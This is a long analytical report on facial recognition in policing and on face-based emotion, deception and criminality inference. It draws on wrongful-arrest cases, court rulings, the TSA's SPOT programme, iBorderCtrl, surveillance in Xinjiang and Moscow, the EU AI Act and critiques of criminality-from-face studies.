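| Trevis Williams, 2025 | New York City | He was eight inches taller than the suspect |

Face-comparison software does not use height, tattoos or pregnancy, so a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to share them with the offender. They are therefore useful checks, and an officer could have made several of them by looking at the person or the full video. Phone and work records take longer to obtain, but police have an obvious reason to request them when a suspect lives hundreds of miles from the crime.

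Officers can also explain away evidence that contradicts a match. Killinger's arrest followed a live alert, not a database search. A Reno casino's system matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's licensing department. A sergeant told the officer to arrest Killinger so that police could check his fingerprints. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened, because such a match required corroboration and he had none.

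Casino staff disagree about how often the system was wrong. In Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the security director says about 10 per cent of alerts were false, while a former guard says close to 50 per cent were and describes false alerts with a score of 100. Either figure was reason enough to take the driving licence seriously.

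### Alain Vizcay Osorio

On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his Texas driving licence looked fake and refused, so he left. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, describes in detail what followed, based on a later court ruling.

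Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, ran the search himself with a clear image from the bank's cameras. The software linked it to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons not given in the ruling, that the profile belonged to Osorio. He also compared the police photograph with the video and decided that they showed the same man. According to the judge's description of the images, the two had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and their heads, haircuts, features and complexions were different.

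Kilmer signed a criminal complaint saying that he had found Osorio's photograph using investigative tools and that it matched the man in the video. He did not mention facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025, and Kentucky jailed him after his extradition. He was released on bail on 24 January after 15 days in custody. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors permanently dropped the case in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska, where he lived, when the man presented the cheque.

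The Post had found that Florence police made four arrests without independent corroboration. In its article, published about a week after Osorio's arrest, the local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the police: "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods." Osorio's case shows that a detective's common sense is a poor safeguard if he has already accepted the software's answer, and that nobody else can correct him without knowing how he made the identification.

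### The ruling in Osorio's lawsuit

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and on 6 November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed the case to proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his central finding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime.

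A warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest, but not if the officer obtained it by knowingly or recklessly misleading the court and the remaining facts would not have justified an arrest. Meredith found that only the reference to investigative tools and the claimed match between the photographs connected Osorio with the bank. The rest of the complaint described the crime. Under the department's own policy, a facial recognition result could not establish probable cause without further investigation, so Kilmer had reason to know that he needed more.

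Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had prohibited relying solely on facial recognition. Meredith replied that earlier rulings against unreliable evidence and reckless false statements were enough, and that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful even without them. He imagined a detective walking down a street and asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank. He wrote that facial recognition is probably more reliable, but that trusting it without question is not very different in principle.

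The ruling is preliminary. Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, could still get immunity based on evidence that emerges later. The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough, which matters because the checks detectives most often add are weak.

Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit shows how a line-up can change the result. She was arrested in Detroit for a carjacking after the victim picked her photograph from a line-up that police assembled after a facial recognition search. Ed White of the Associated Press reported in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a judge called her arrest troubling but dismissed the claim in August 2025. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not immediately known of evidence ruling her out as an accomplice.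 The two cases differ in other ways, including what each officer told the court, but together they suggest that a contaminated line-up may shield a detective from liability even though it does little to protect an innocent suspect. Detroit has since barred arrests based only on a match and a resulting line-up.

### What judges do not learn

In Reid's case, a Louisiana detective used wording similar to Kilmer's, telling the judge that "a credible source" had identified Reid without mentioning that the source was Clearview AI. A detective in Baton Rouge then relied on that identification to get a second warrant for a similar theft. The sheriff's office had also used the same wording to get warrants from the same judge against two other people for the original theft. It later withdrew those two warrants. Reid spent six days in jail and received a $200,000 settlement.

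Detectives may also receive a match without learning where it came from. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail, a bank investigator sent a suspect's picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The bank told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search. It told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. As a result, one search began to look like separate identifications in three counties.

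In a Cleveland murder case, police got a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home without telling the judge that facial recognition had led them to him. The software had returned "multiple photos of multiple people", according to police testimony in ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns*. Had the judge known, they could have asked how good the image was, how many candidates the software returned and what other evidence police had. A court later excluded the evidence from Tolbert's home, but that ruling does not establish whether he was the right man.

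### The missing denominator

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests in the United States. ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes Dillon as one of them. Yu and Wessler had earlier named 14, including Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix and Beau Burgess in Orlando, and Richardson brings the total to 15. Their list omits Osorio, whose case had already reached a court, so the count appears to be missing at least one case. It also omits Vernau, because the software identified him correctly. The ACLU counts only American cases, which excludes Alvi Choudhury, whom British police wrongly arrested after a match.

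The total can't show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody knows how many arrests begin with a match. If American police had made 1,500 such arrests since 2019, 15 wrongful ones would be 1 per cent, but if they had made 150,000, the rate would be 0.01 per cent. Both rates would be ten times higher if only a tenth of the wrongful arrests were known.

Figures for facial recognition searches are scattered, and the ones cited here don't show how many searches led to an arrest or how many of those arrests were correct. Police in Middleburg Heights, an Ohio suburb of 15,000 people, ran 1,377 searches in 2025, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. Their chief said that one case could involve several searches and that some were for other agencies. Cuyahoga County recorded 975 searches in nearly six months for 158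 police agencies, which officials would not name. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools.

Some searches do not appear in the records of the department that uses the results. Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, a summary of the Post's project, says police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them, and that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the technology. Only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure when the Post published its review. Defendants who never learn of a search can't attribute a wrongful arrest to it, and errors may go uncounted when people plead guilty to get out of jail.

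The known cases are also unusual because most of the people arrested could prove they were innocent. Lipps had bank records, and Richardson and Osorio had evidence that they were at work in other states. Gatlin thought he had been at home with his family, but police first approached him eight months after the crime and he could not prove it. A lookalike who lives near the scene and was alone at the time of the crime might never clear their name. These cases therefore don't show that an alibi check catches nearly every false match.

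The racial makeup of the known cases is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Seven of the eight people in the Post's review were Black, which is consistent with the higher false match rates that NIST found for some groups. But that proportion also depends on whom police search for, whose photographs are in the database and which cases lawyers and journalists discover.

The cases don't show whether facial recognition causes more wrongful arrests than it prevents. The National Registry of Exonerations has recorded 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, many from before police used this software. A correct match could spare an innocent person whom a witness would otherwise have accused. Facial recognition also helped investigators identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. They also gathered phone location data and other evidence, and the investigation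 led to more than 1,200 convictions.

Police could supply much of the missing information by logging every search, including those they request from another agency, and recording what other evidence they had before an arrest and how the case ended. Dropped charges or a conviction would not always show whether the match was correct, but an independent reviewer could check a random sample of cases, including those in which nobody had complained, against evidence that did not depend on facial appearance.

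## Validation studies of reading behaviour from faces

Bank records cleared Angela Lipps by contradicting the police claim that she was in Fargo at the time of the fraud. If software had instead labelled her "angry" or "suspicious" as she passed a camera, no record could have contradicted the label. Two guards who watch the same clip may disagree about the label, and often nobody can establish which of them is right.

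Behavioural assessment is hard to test. Researchers can measure false matches using photographs of people whose identities they already know, but to measure how often software is right about anger, they first need another way to find out who is angry. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, found that every available method depends on human judgement to some degree. Heart rate, sweating and brain activity vary too much from one angry person to the next to identify anger. Most researchers therefore ask people what they felt, or assume that a situation made them feel a certain way.

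### From a lowered eyebrow to a guard's approach

A system that reads emotion from faces relies on a separate inference at each step.

| Step | Example | What it assumes | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to movement | "Eyebrows lowered" | The picture shows a movement, not a shadow or a naturally heavy brow | A trained person watching the video |
| Movement to label | "Angry" | People who lower their eyebrows like this are angry | At best, the person's own account |
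| Label to score | "Angry, 0.87" | The face closely resembles others with that label | Labels that other people gave the face |
| Score to action | A guard approaches | An angry person is likely to cause trouble | What the person does if nobody intervenes |

The first step, detecting facial movements, has the best evidence. Human experts describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which assigns each visible movement a number but not a meaning. Lowered eyebrows, for instance, are action unit 4. Barrett and colleagues report that software agreed with these experts more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed pictures. In a 2017 competition between 38 algorithms, accuracy on everyday pictures was below 83 per cent. Software has probably improved since then, but detecting lowered eyebrows more accurately wouldn't show that the person is angry.

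The 0.87 in the third step measures how well the face fits a category that people created by labelling pictures. Like a similarity score, it isn't a probability.

### How often people make the expected face

The second step depends on what Barrett and colleagues call the common view, that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and so on. They tested this view for reliability, which is how often people with a certain emotion make the expected face, and specificity, which is how well that face distinguishes the emotion from everything else. For example, people may also scowl when they are concentrating.

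Reliability was weak. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols that combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, which is more often than chance would predict. The figure ranged from 11 to 35 per cent for different emotions. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 33 of 174 produced the broad, eye-wrinkling smile that many psychologists regard as the sign of real happiness. In the first study, every fighter who smiled this way was interacting with somebody at the time.

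Specificity is largely unknown, because most researchers did not report how often people made the face without feeling the emotion. Specificity matters a great deal when a camera is used in a public place. Suppose one shopper in 100 is angry, and 22 per cent of angry shoppers scowl, as do 5 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 shoppers, 22 angry people and 495 others would scowl. Even if software detected scowls perfectly, labelling everyone who scowled as angry would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time.

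### What the critics have shown

Few scientists defend the simplest version of the common view. Many who think emotions have typical expressions accept that people vary, and explain the variation partly by social rules and efforts to hide feelings. Others think the research has used too few categories. In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) propose a much more detailed classification of emotion than the usual six categories of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

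A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, provides some of the strongest evidence on this side. Its researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to 2,185 videos chosen to provoke emotion. Participants reported at least 21 kinds of emotional experience. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across these cultures, although many expressions were subtler in Japan. The researchers could predict the average experience of a video very accurately from the faces of everyone who watched it.

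That result is compatible with weak evidence from any one face, because averaging removes individual differences. If *r* is the correlation between one person's expression and feeling, and *k* people who feel the same thing watch each video, the correlation for the group average is:

r_k = √[k r² ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r²)]

Duran and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.31 for individuals. With 100 viewers per video, the formula raises it to about 0.96. This is only an illustration, because real viewers don't all feel the same thing, but it shows why a method could work well for testing films and badly for deciding whom to stop. The cross-cultural study found large differences between individuals.

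Its findings are therefore a serious objection to the view that faces carry no emotional information, but Barrett and colleagues did not claim that. The findings are much less useful to a security company. Some of the states that might interest a guard may have no distinctive facial expression. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, fear and anger have facial expressions, but jealousy, envy and regret appear not to. None of this research identified a facial expression that shows someone is planning to steal.

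### Accuracy about labels and accuracy about people

Developers often train and test emotion software on pictures that other people have labelled. An accuracy of 95 per cent on such a test means that the software gave the same label as those people 95 per cent of the time. The people in the pictures might have felt something else, and many were only posing.

The way researchers collect labels can also create agreement. In many experiments, participants choose from a short list of emotion words, and most pick "angry" for a scowl. Barrett and colleagues describe experiments in which people called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" when they were offered other descriptions. Agreement falls further when people use their own words, especially outside industrialised societies. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently read a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat to attack, whereas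 Western researchers call it fear.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three questions: what faces people make, how accurately others can tell what they feel, and how others respond to the way a face looks. A posed photograph can help answer the last question, but it can't show whether software detects real anger, because the person in it may not have been angry. The paper is conceptual and reports no new test of software, but its distinction is worth raising with vendors. A guard deciding whether to confront somebody needs to know what that person feels, while an advertiser choosing a cheerful photograph needs to know only how the face looks to others.

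### Officers who looked for stress and deception

The longest public record of using behaviour to select people comes from American airports, where human officers observed passengers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began deploying its behaviour detection programme, SPOT, across the country in 2007. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost roughly $900 million.

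GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) describes a screening process much like a watchlist alert, but with a points total instead of a similarity score. Officers typically watched a passenger for less than 30 seconds and added points for signs of stress, fear or deception. They searched passengers who reached a threshold and drew them into casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. Officers called the police if a passenger reached a second threshold or if they found something such as a forged document.

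GAO found little scientific support for detecting lies from behaviour. It examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people told lies from truth about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One review found that police and other trained professionals did no better than anyone else. Another found that people tend to move less when lying, although many observers expect them to fidget more.

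The officers also applied the signs inconsistently. Of the 25 GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some behaviours differently. Over two years at 49 airports, individual officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours worked. Differences between passengers might explain part of that range, but TSA couldn't supply the data to show it.

At those airports, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of those screened. The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, outstanding warrants and undeclared cash. An arrest for an outstanding warrant doesn't show that the officer had detected an intention to attack an aircraft, since a search of anyone might have uncovered the warrant.

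DHS had evidence from a 2011 study it had commissioned, in which SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of high risk. But officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have checked them less carefully. Those passengers also started with few points or none, while passengers selected by SPOT had already reached the first threshold. Both groups needed the same total before officers would call the police, so the SPOT group was more likely to face arrest.

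DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding and called its statistical analysis misleading. GAO replied that it had repeated the DHS study's method before extending it. The DHS study found that 14 of 41 signs were associated with outcomes such as arrests, and GAO's analysis found 18, but both used records that GAO considered unreliable.

A small study of a similar programme in another country suggests that the officers may have been responding more to passengers' physical characteristics than to their behaviour. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to face further questioning. When researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical characteristics, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the first result had more to do with profiling than with behaviour.

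TSA later shortened its list of signs, which included how people swallowed and how wide their eyes were open. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list and found valid, relevant evidence in three, which supported eight of the 36 signs. Most of the others were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and presentations.

### The iBorderCtrl lie detector

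GAO's findings concern people watching without technical help, and it noted that software might eventually combine signs that people miss. The European Union funded an attempt to build such a system, called iBorderCtrl. Meyer (2018) reports in *AI Lie Detector?* that the €4.5 million project planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would upload their documents before the trip and answer questions from a computer-animated border guard while software looked for signs of lying.

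SecurityBrief UK reported that the system would check the traveller's documents, fingerprints, palm veins and face at the border, then recalculate the risk they posed before a human guard took over. AlgorithmWatch describes a further tool for finding patterns across all the data the project collected. A guard who saw only a combined risk score couldn't tell whether it came from a doubtful passport, which they could examine, or from a facial expression the system had flagged.

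The accuracy figure most often quoted for the lie detector comes from a separate test by researchers in Manchester, not from the border trial. The Intercept (2019) reports that they tested the system on 32 people and measured 75 per cent accuracy. The researchers acknowledged that the group had fewer women than men and fewer Asian or Arabic participants than white Europeans. If 75 per cent means the system was right about 24 of the 32 people, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 87 per cent, even for people like the participants.

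Even if the 75 per cent figure is accurate, the system would make a poor border check. Suppose it correctly classified 75 per cent of liars and 75 per cent of honest travellers, and one traveller in 1,000 lied. Among a million travellers, it would flag 750 liars and 249,750 honest people, so about 0.3 per cent of its warnings would be right. A warning would multiply the odds that someone was lying by three, whereas an alert from the street camera in the earlier example multiplied the odds that someone was wanted by 8,000. An observer who was right 54 per cent of the time would multiply the odds of lying by about 1.2.

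A guard might catch some mistakes by questioning travellers, but a quarter of honest travellers would have to be questioned. They might also seem nervous because a machine had just flagged them as lying.

Johansson (2020), answering for the European Commission in *Parliamentary question*, said that the project had ended and that deception detection was only one of several components. Detailed results were not yet available. The Intercept reported that campaigners who requested documents about the project received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out. Releasing error rates for honest travellers would not tell anyone how to beat the method, though keeping the method itself secret might make it harder for smugglers to defeat. According to MIT Technology Review, the psychology behind AI lie detectors is even weaker than the research behind the polygraph.

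### What happened at British railway stations

Network Rail, which runs much of Britain's railway infrastructure, tried AI cameras at stations to detect problems such as trespassers, overcrowding and slippery floors. Big Brother Watch reported in *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) that documents it obtained covered eight stations, and that some of the systems analysed passengers' age, gender and emotions. According to TechSpot, cameras photographed people crossing a "virtual tripwire" at the ticket barriers and sent the images to Amazon's Rekognition software.

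Network Rail denies that anyone analysed emotions. The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* reports that Network Rail did use Rekognition to estimate age and gender but has stopped. The supplier, Purple Transform, also said it had ruled out emotion detection, according to Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways*.

The documents show an interest in passengers' feelings. The Press and Journal quotes Network Rail's suggestion that the data could "measure satisfaction" and help to "maximise advertising and retail revenue". But the software's ability to label emotions and a plan to use the labels don't prove that anyone used them. Records of what Rekognition returned for each picture could settle the question.

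Measuring average satisfaction is a more plausible use than picking out an angry passenger, because individual differences partly cancel out. Even so, a passenger might frown at a ticket barrier because of a late train, a heavy bag or a ticket that won't scan. Amazon warns customers in its documentation that Rekognition assesses only how a face looks, and that they should not use it to determine what somebody feels. A station manager could instead survey some passengers to find out whether they are satisfied.

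### Why a second look rarely helps

Someone checking software's label of "agitated" usually has one clip and nothing to compare it with. They can notice that the software has mistaken a shadow for a frown, or that the person has just missed a train. If they agree that the person is frowning, they still have to guess why, and studies of lie detection give little reason to trust that guess.

Asking the person may not show whether an "angry" label was correct. A calm person can become agitated when a guard stops them, which seems to confirm the label. People can also deny being angry whether or not they are, so the reviewer rarely finds out.

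Combining independent human and machine ratings worked for matching faces because researchers knew which pairs showed the same person and could tell whether the combination was better. They can't do the same for "suspicious" until they define it as something observable. Officers can search for a weapon or examine a document that may be false. These checks can correct a decision to detain somebody, but they test something different from what the software rated. A wrong label still harms the people who are searched because of it.

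### The case for drowsiness alarms

Driver monitoring is a stronger case for reading faces. A camera can measure how long a driver's eyes stay closed, and researchers can compare that with reaction times, brain activity or a car drifting out of its lane. The software doesn't have to detect whether the driver is bored or sad. An error usually causes an unnecessary beep, and the driver knows more than any outside reviewer about whether they are tired.

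These advantages apply only to a particular use. A haulage company that sends the same alarms to a manager for disciplinary decisions makes each error more serious and gives the decision to somebody who can't feel how tired the driver is. The company would also need to check that the software doesn't mistake narrow eyes or reflections on glasses for drowsiness. A general label such as "inattentive" is even less reliable, because a driver or student can look away while concentrating or look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

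### What the European Union bans

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key weaknesses of emotion recognition, the same three problems Barrett and colleagues identified. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where a person may be unable to refuse.

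The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover software that analyses only the text of an email. Fatigue and pain count as physical states, not emotions, so the ban doesn't cover drowsiness alarms. Software may also detect an obvious smile or frown, as long as nobody infers an emotion from it.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply these distinctions to some current products. A call centre may not use webcams to track whether its staff are angry. A university may use eye tracking in an online exam to see whether a student is looking at forbidden material, but not if the software also infers anxiety. Even legal eye tracking can lead to wrong conclusions, because a student who looks away from the screen may be reading notes or just thinking, and the reviewer would need to see the desk to tell which.

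Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. Organisations must normally inform the people they use it on, except for some law enforcement uses. Lie detectors for police and border authorities are also classified as high-risk, so the emotion ban alone would not stop a successor to iBorderCtrl.

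The guidelines also say that the EU's ban doesn't prevent a shop or bank from using cameras to detect customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided it has safeguards and doesn't monitor its employees. But inferring from camera footage that a customer is about to commit a robbery has no better scientific support than inferring whether a cashier is cheerful, which the ban forbids, and a mistake could lead a guard to confront an innocent person.

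## Evidence on predicting conduct from recognition data

Predictive use means using recognition data or facial images to estimate what a person will do, as when a camera picks out a customer who seems about to rob a shop. One approach is to record where identified people go and whom they meet, then flag anyone whose record looks unusual. Another is to judge character from the face itself, which does not require knowing whose face it is. Tracking can go wrong even when every identification is correct, because a person's movements may be only weakly related to what they will do next. Judging character from a face has the more basic problem that the face may contain no information about character.

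### The app behind Xinjiang's police platform

Police in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live, have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data about residents and pick out people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) analyses the phone app officials used to connect to it. The organisation obtained a copy in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to take the software apart and recreate the screens officials would see. Because they had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, they could read the app's questions and menus, but not the records of real people or the full rules for raising an alert. The copy dated from November 2017, so it can't show how the platform works now.

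The platform received data from street cameras (some with facial recognition), checkpoints, and devices that detect nearby phones. It also used records of electricity use and petrol station visits, and officials' notes from home visits. Facial recognition was one of several ways to identify the person whose movements were recorded. Checkpoints could also identify people by their identity cards or, without their knowledge, by their phones.

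| What triggered an alert | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Whether the household had bought appliances, was renovating, or had "no explanation" |
| Someone other than the owner buying petrol for a car | Why the driver and the owner were different people |
| A car that had dropped out of the tracking data | Whether it was under repair, sold, lent or outside Xinjiang |
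| A long stay abroad | The reason, contacts abroad and what was on the person's phone |
| A relative with a new phone number | Why the relative had changed it |

The officer then recorded on a form whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further police investigation. For people recognised at checkpoints, the possible instructions were to collect information, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately.

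Many of the rules were simple. For example, an officer had to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. Using that rule to predict violence would require evidence that people who borrow cars are more likely to be violent. Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the flagged behaviours had no clear connection with terrorism.

The officer formally had a strong role, with time to visit the person and a menu that included innocent explanations. But an officer who cleared someone took a personal risk, like the soldier in Hebron who overrules a refusal. Supervisors used the app to score officials on their work, and the authorities running the security campaign also detained officials they considered disloyal.

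Chinese authorities say the surveillance counters separatism, terrorism and extremism. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. There had been violent attacks there, including a 2014 market bombing in Urumqi. But Chinese law defines terrorism very broadly, and the arrest total doesn't show that the platform found people planning attacks. The companies that built the system and the app did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions.

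### Preventive detentions in Moscow

In May 2022, police stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, as he entered the Moscow metro on his way to an anti-war protest. According to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, officers told him that the metro's cameras had flagged him because of his activism. A little over a week earlier, he had stood alone in a square with a poster calling for peace. Police released him without charge, but detained him again on his way home that day and again in June, August and September.

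OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022. More than half were on two national holidays, 37 on 9 May and 43 on 12 June, according to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Police held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. The practice began before the invasion of Ukraine. Reuters' *'Face control'* (2021) describes a photo blogger whom police detained on his way to a rally in January 2021.

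The cameras had apparently identified most of these people correctly, but the assumption that they were about to protest was doubtful, and the officers who stopped them could not check it. The journalist Pyotr Ivanov told the press freedom group IPI that the police who stopped him on 12 June knew only that the system had flagged him. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022) reports that officers told other people they stopped that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin".

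Detaining someone also makes it impossible to observe whether the prediction was right. Chernyshov was going to a protest, but another detained man was going to the theatre with his wife and children. If neither reaches a protest, the police can count both detentions as successes.

The Kremlin referred Reuters to the Moscow mayor's office, but neither that office nor the Interior Ministry replied. Later that year, police began using the city's cameras to find men avoiding military service. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites media reports that they had detained at least seven in a month.

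### The Glukhin judgment

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and identified him within two days, although the pictures did not include his name. A week after the protest, they arrested him at a metro station. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a demonstration involving a "quickly (de)assembled object".

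In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. The judges said live facial recognition required the highest level of justification, which a peaceful protest and a minor offence did not provide. Police were pursuing Glukhin for something he had already done, so his case did not involve a prediction. A preventive detention would be even harder to justify on this test, since there may be no offence at all. The judges did not decide whether police may ever use the technology, and they accepted that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification.

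Russia argued that the police had acted lawfully and that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted people. It neither admitted nor explicitly denied using facial recognition, and Russian law did not require police to record its use. The judges inferred that police had used it from the speed of the identification and from Russia's reliance on a decree about metro cameras. Few people could prove this in an ordinary Russian court. Reuters reviewed Russian cases that relied on surveillance and found that about 90 per cent of 153 appeals against findings of guilt failed.

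The European Court can't hear complaints about Russian detentions that took place after 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgment remains relevant to countries that are still parties.

### How one alert leads to another

Tracking can also produce its own evidence. An alert leads police to stop someone, the stop creates a record, and the record makes another alert more likely.

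Former Xinjiang residents described part of this process to Human Rights Watch. A man using the name Alim said he moved around freely for a week after police released him from detention, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him the list changed every day and that he should avoid public places. Another man, Nur, said his family's identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the authorities detained him. These accounts suggest that a detention can cause later alerts, but they do not show how often this happens. Chernyshov's repeated detentions are harder to interpret, because he handed out anti-war badges in June and police may have been reacting to that.

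For an invented example, suppose Anna and Marta behave in exactly the same way, but Anna passes eight cameras each working day and Marta passes two. The chance of an alert at each camera starts at 0.1 per cent. Every alert leads to a stop, and every stop on file adds another 0.1 percentage points to that chance. After *m* cameras, the expected number of stops is:

(1 + 0.001)^m − 1

| | Cameras passed in a year | Expected stops if records have no effect | Expected stops if records raise the risk |
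|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anna | 2,000 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Marta | 500 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Anna passes four times as many cameras as Marta but can expect about ten times as many stops. If an analyst tried to compare them fairly by dividing each woman's stops by the number of cameras she passed, Anna would still look about two and a half times as suspicious, because her earlier stops have raised her chance of being stopped at each camera.

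Luck also affects how often someone is stopped. Of 100 people with Anna's commute and behaviour, about 14 would have no stops in a year, while police would stop about 23 at least ten times. An officer reading the files could mistake those 23 for a distinct group of troublemakers.

The effect depends on what police do after they stop someone and find nothing. If they then removed that person from the list, the stop could make another alert less likely.

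To find this effect in a real system, researchers would need a log of every recognition, including those that raised no alert, and the reason for each alert. They could then compare routes where a city adds cameras with routes where it doesn't. A randomised test would be stronger. Police could randomly exclude half of the stops that found nothing from the data that generates alerts, then check whether the people in the excluded stops get fewer alerts afterwards than the people in the other half.

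Researchers would also need evidence of what people had done, gathered independently of the alerts. Officers could run the same checks on a random sample of people and on people with long recognition records. If they found offences equally often in both groups, the records would measure exposure to cameras rather than conduct.

### Criminality from a photograph

*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) defends Wu and Zhang's claim that software can distinguish criminals from other people by their faces alone. They collected 1,856 identity-style photographs of Chinese men, 730 of whom they classed as criminals, and trained four kinds of software to separate the two groups. The best, a neural network, was right 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for labelling every man a non-criminal.

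The criminals' pictures were government identity photographs that police had supplied or published. The others came from the internet, mostly from the websites of employers such as estate agents and law firms. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that any consistent difference between the two sources would match the criminal label perfectly, so a network could score well by learning where a photograph came from.

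Wu and Zhang had tried to rule this out. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which is good evidence that the software had not just memorised the pictures. But random labels also break the link between label and source, so this test can't rule out the source. They also added enough visual noise to drown out traces of individual cameras. The network's accuracy fell to 77 per cent, still well above guessing, but noise would not remove a difference in expression.

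Critics suggested that the non-criminals were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked somewhat more relaxed. They had controlled for obvious expressions but not for faint ones. Their measurements fit the critics' explanation quite well. One of the most useful features was the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. It was about 20 per cent smaller for the criminals, and smiling widens it. This doesn't prove that expression and source explain the whole result. A fairer test would use official photographs of both groups, taken in the same way before anyone was convicted.

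Even that test would need a sensible definition of a criminal. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he is planning it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. It is not obvious when his face should change category. Wu and Zhang's labels were also uncertain, because 330 of their "criminals" were wanted suspects. They later called it "a serious oversight" to treat convictions as the truth.

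They also calculated that a man whom the software labelled a criminal would have a 4.39 per cent chance of being one, using a detection rate of 89 per cent, a false alarm rate of 7 per cent and a crime rate of 0.36 per cent. They strongly opposed any practical use of the method.

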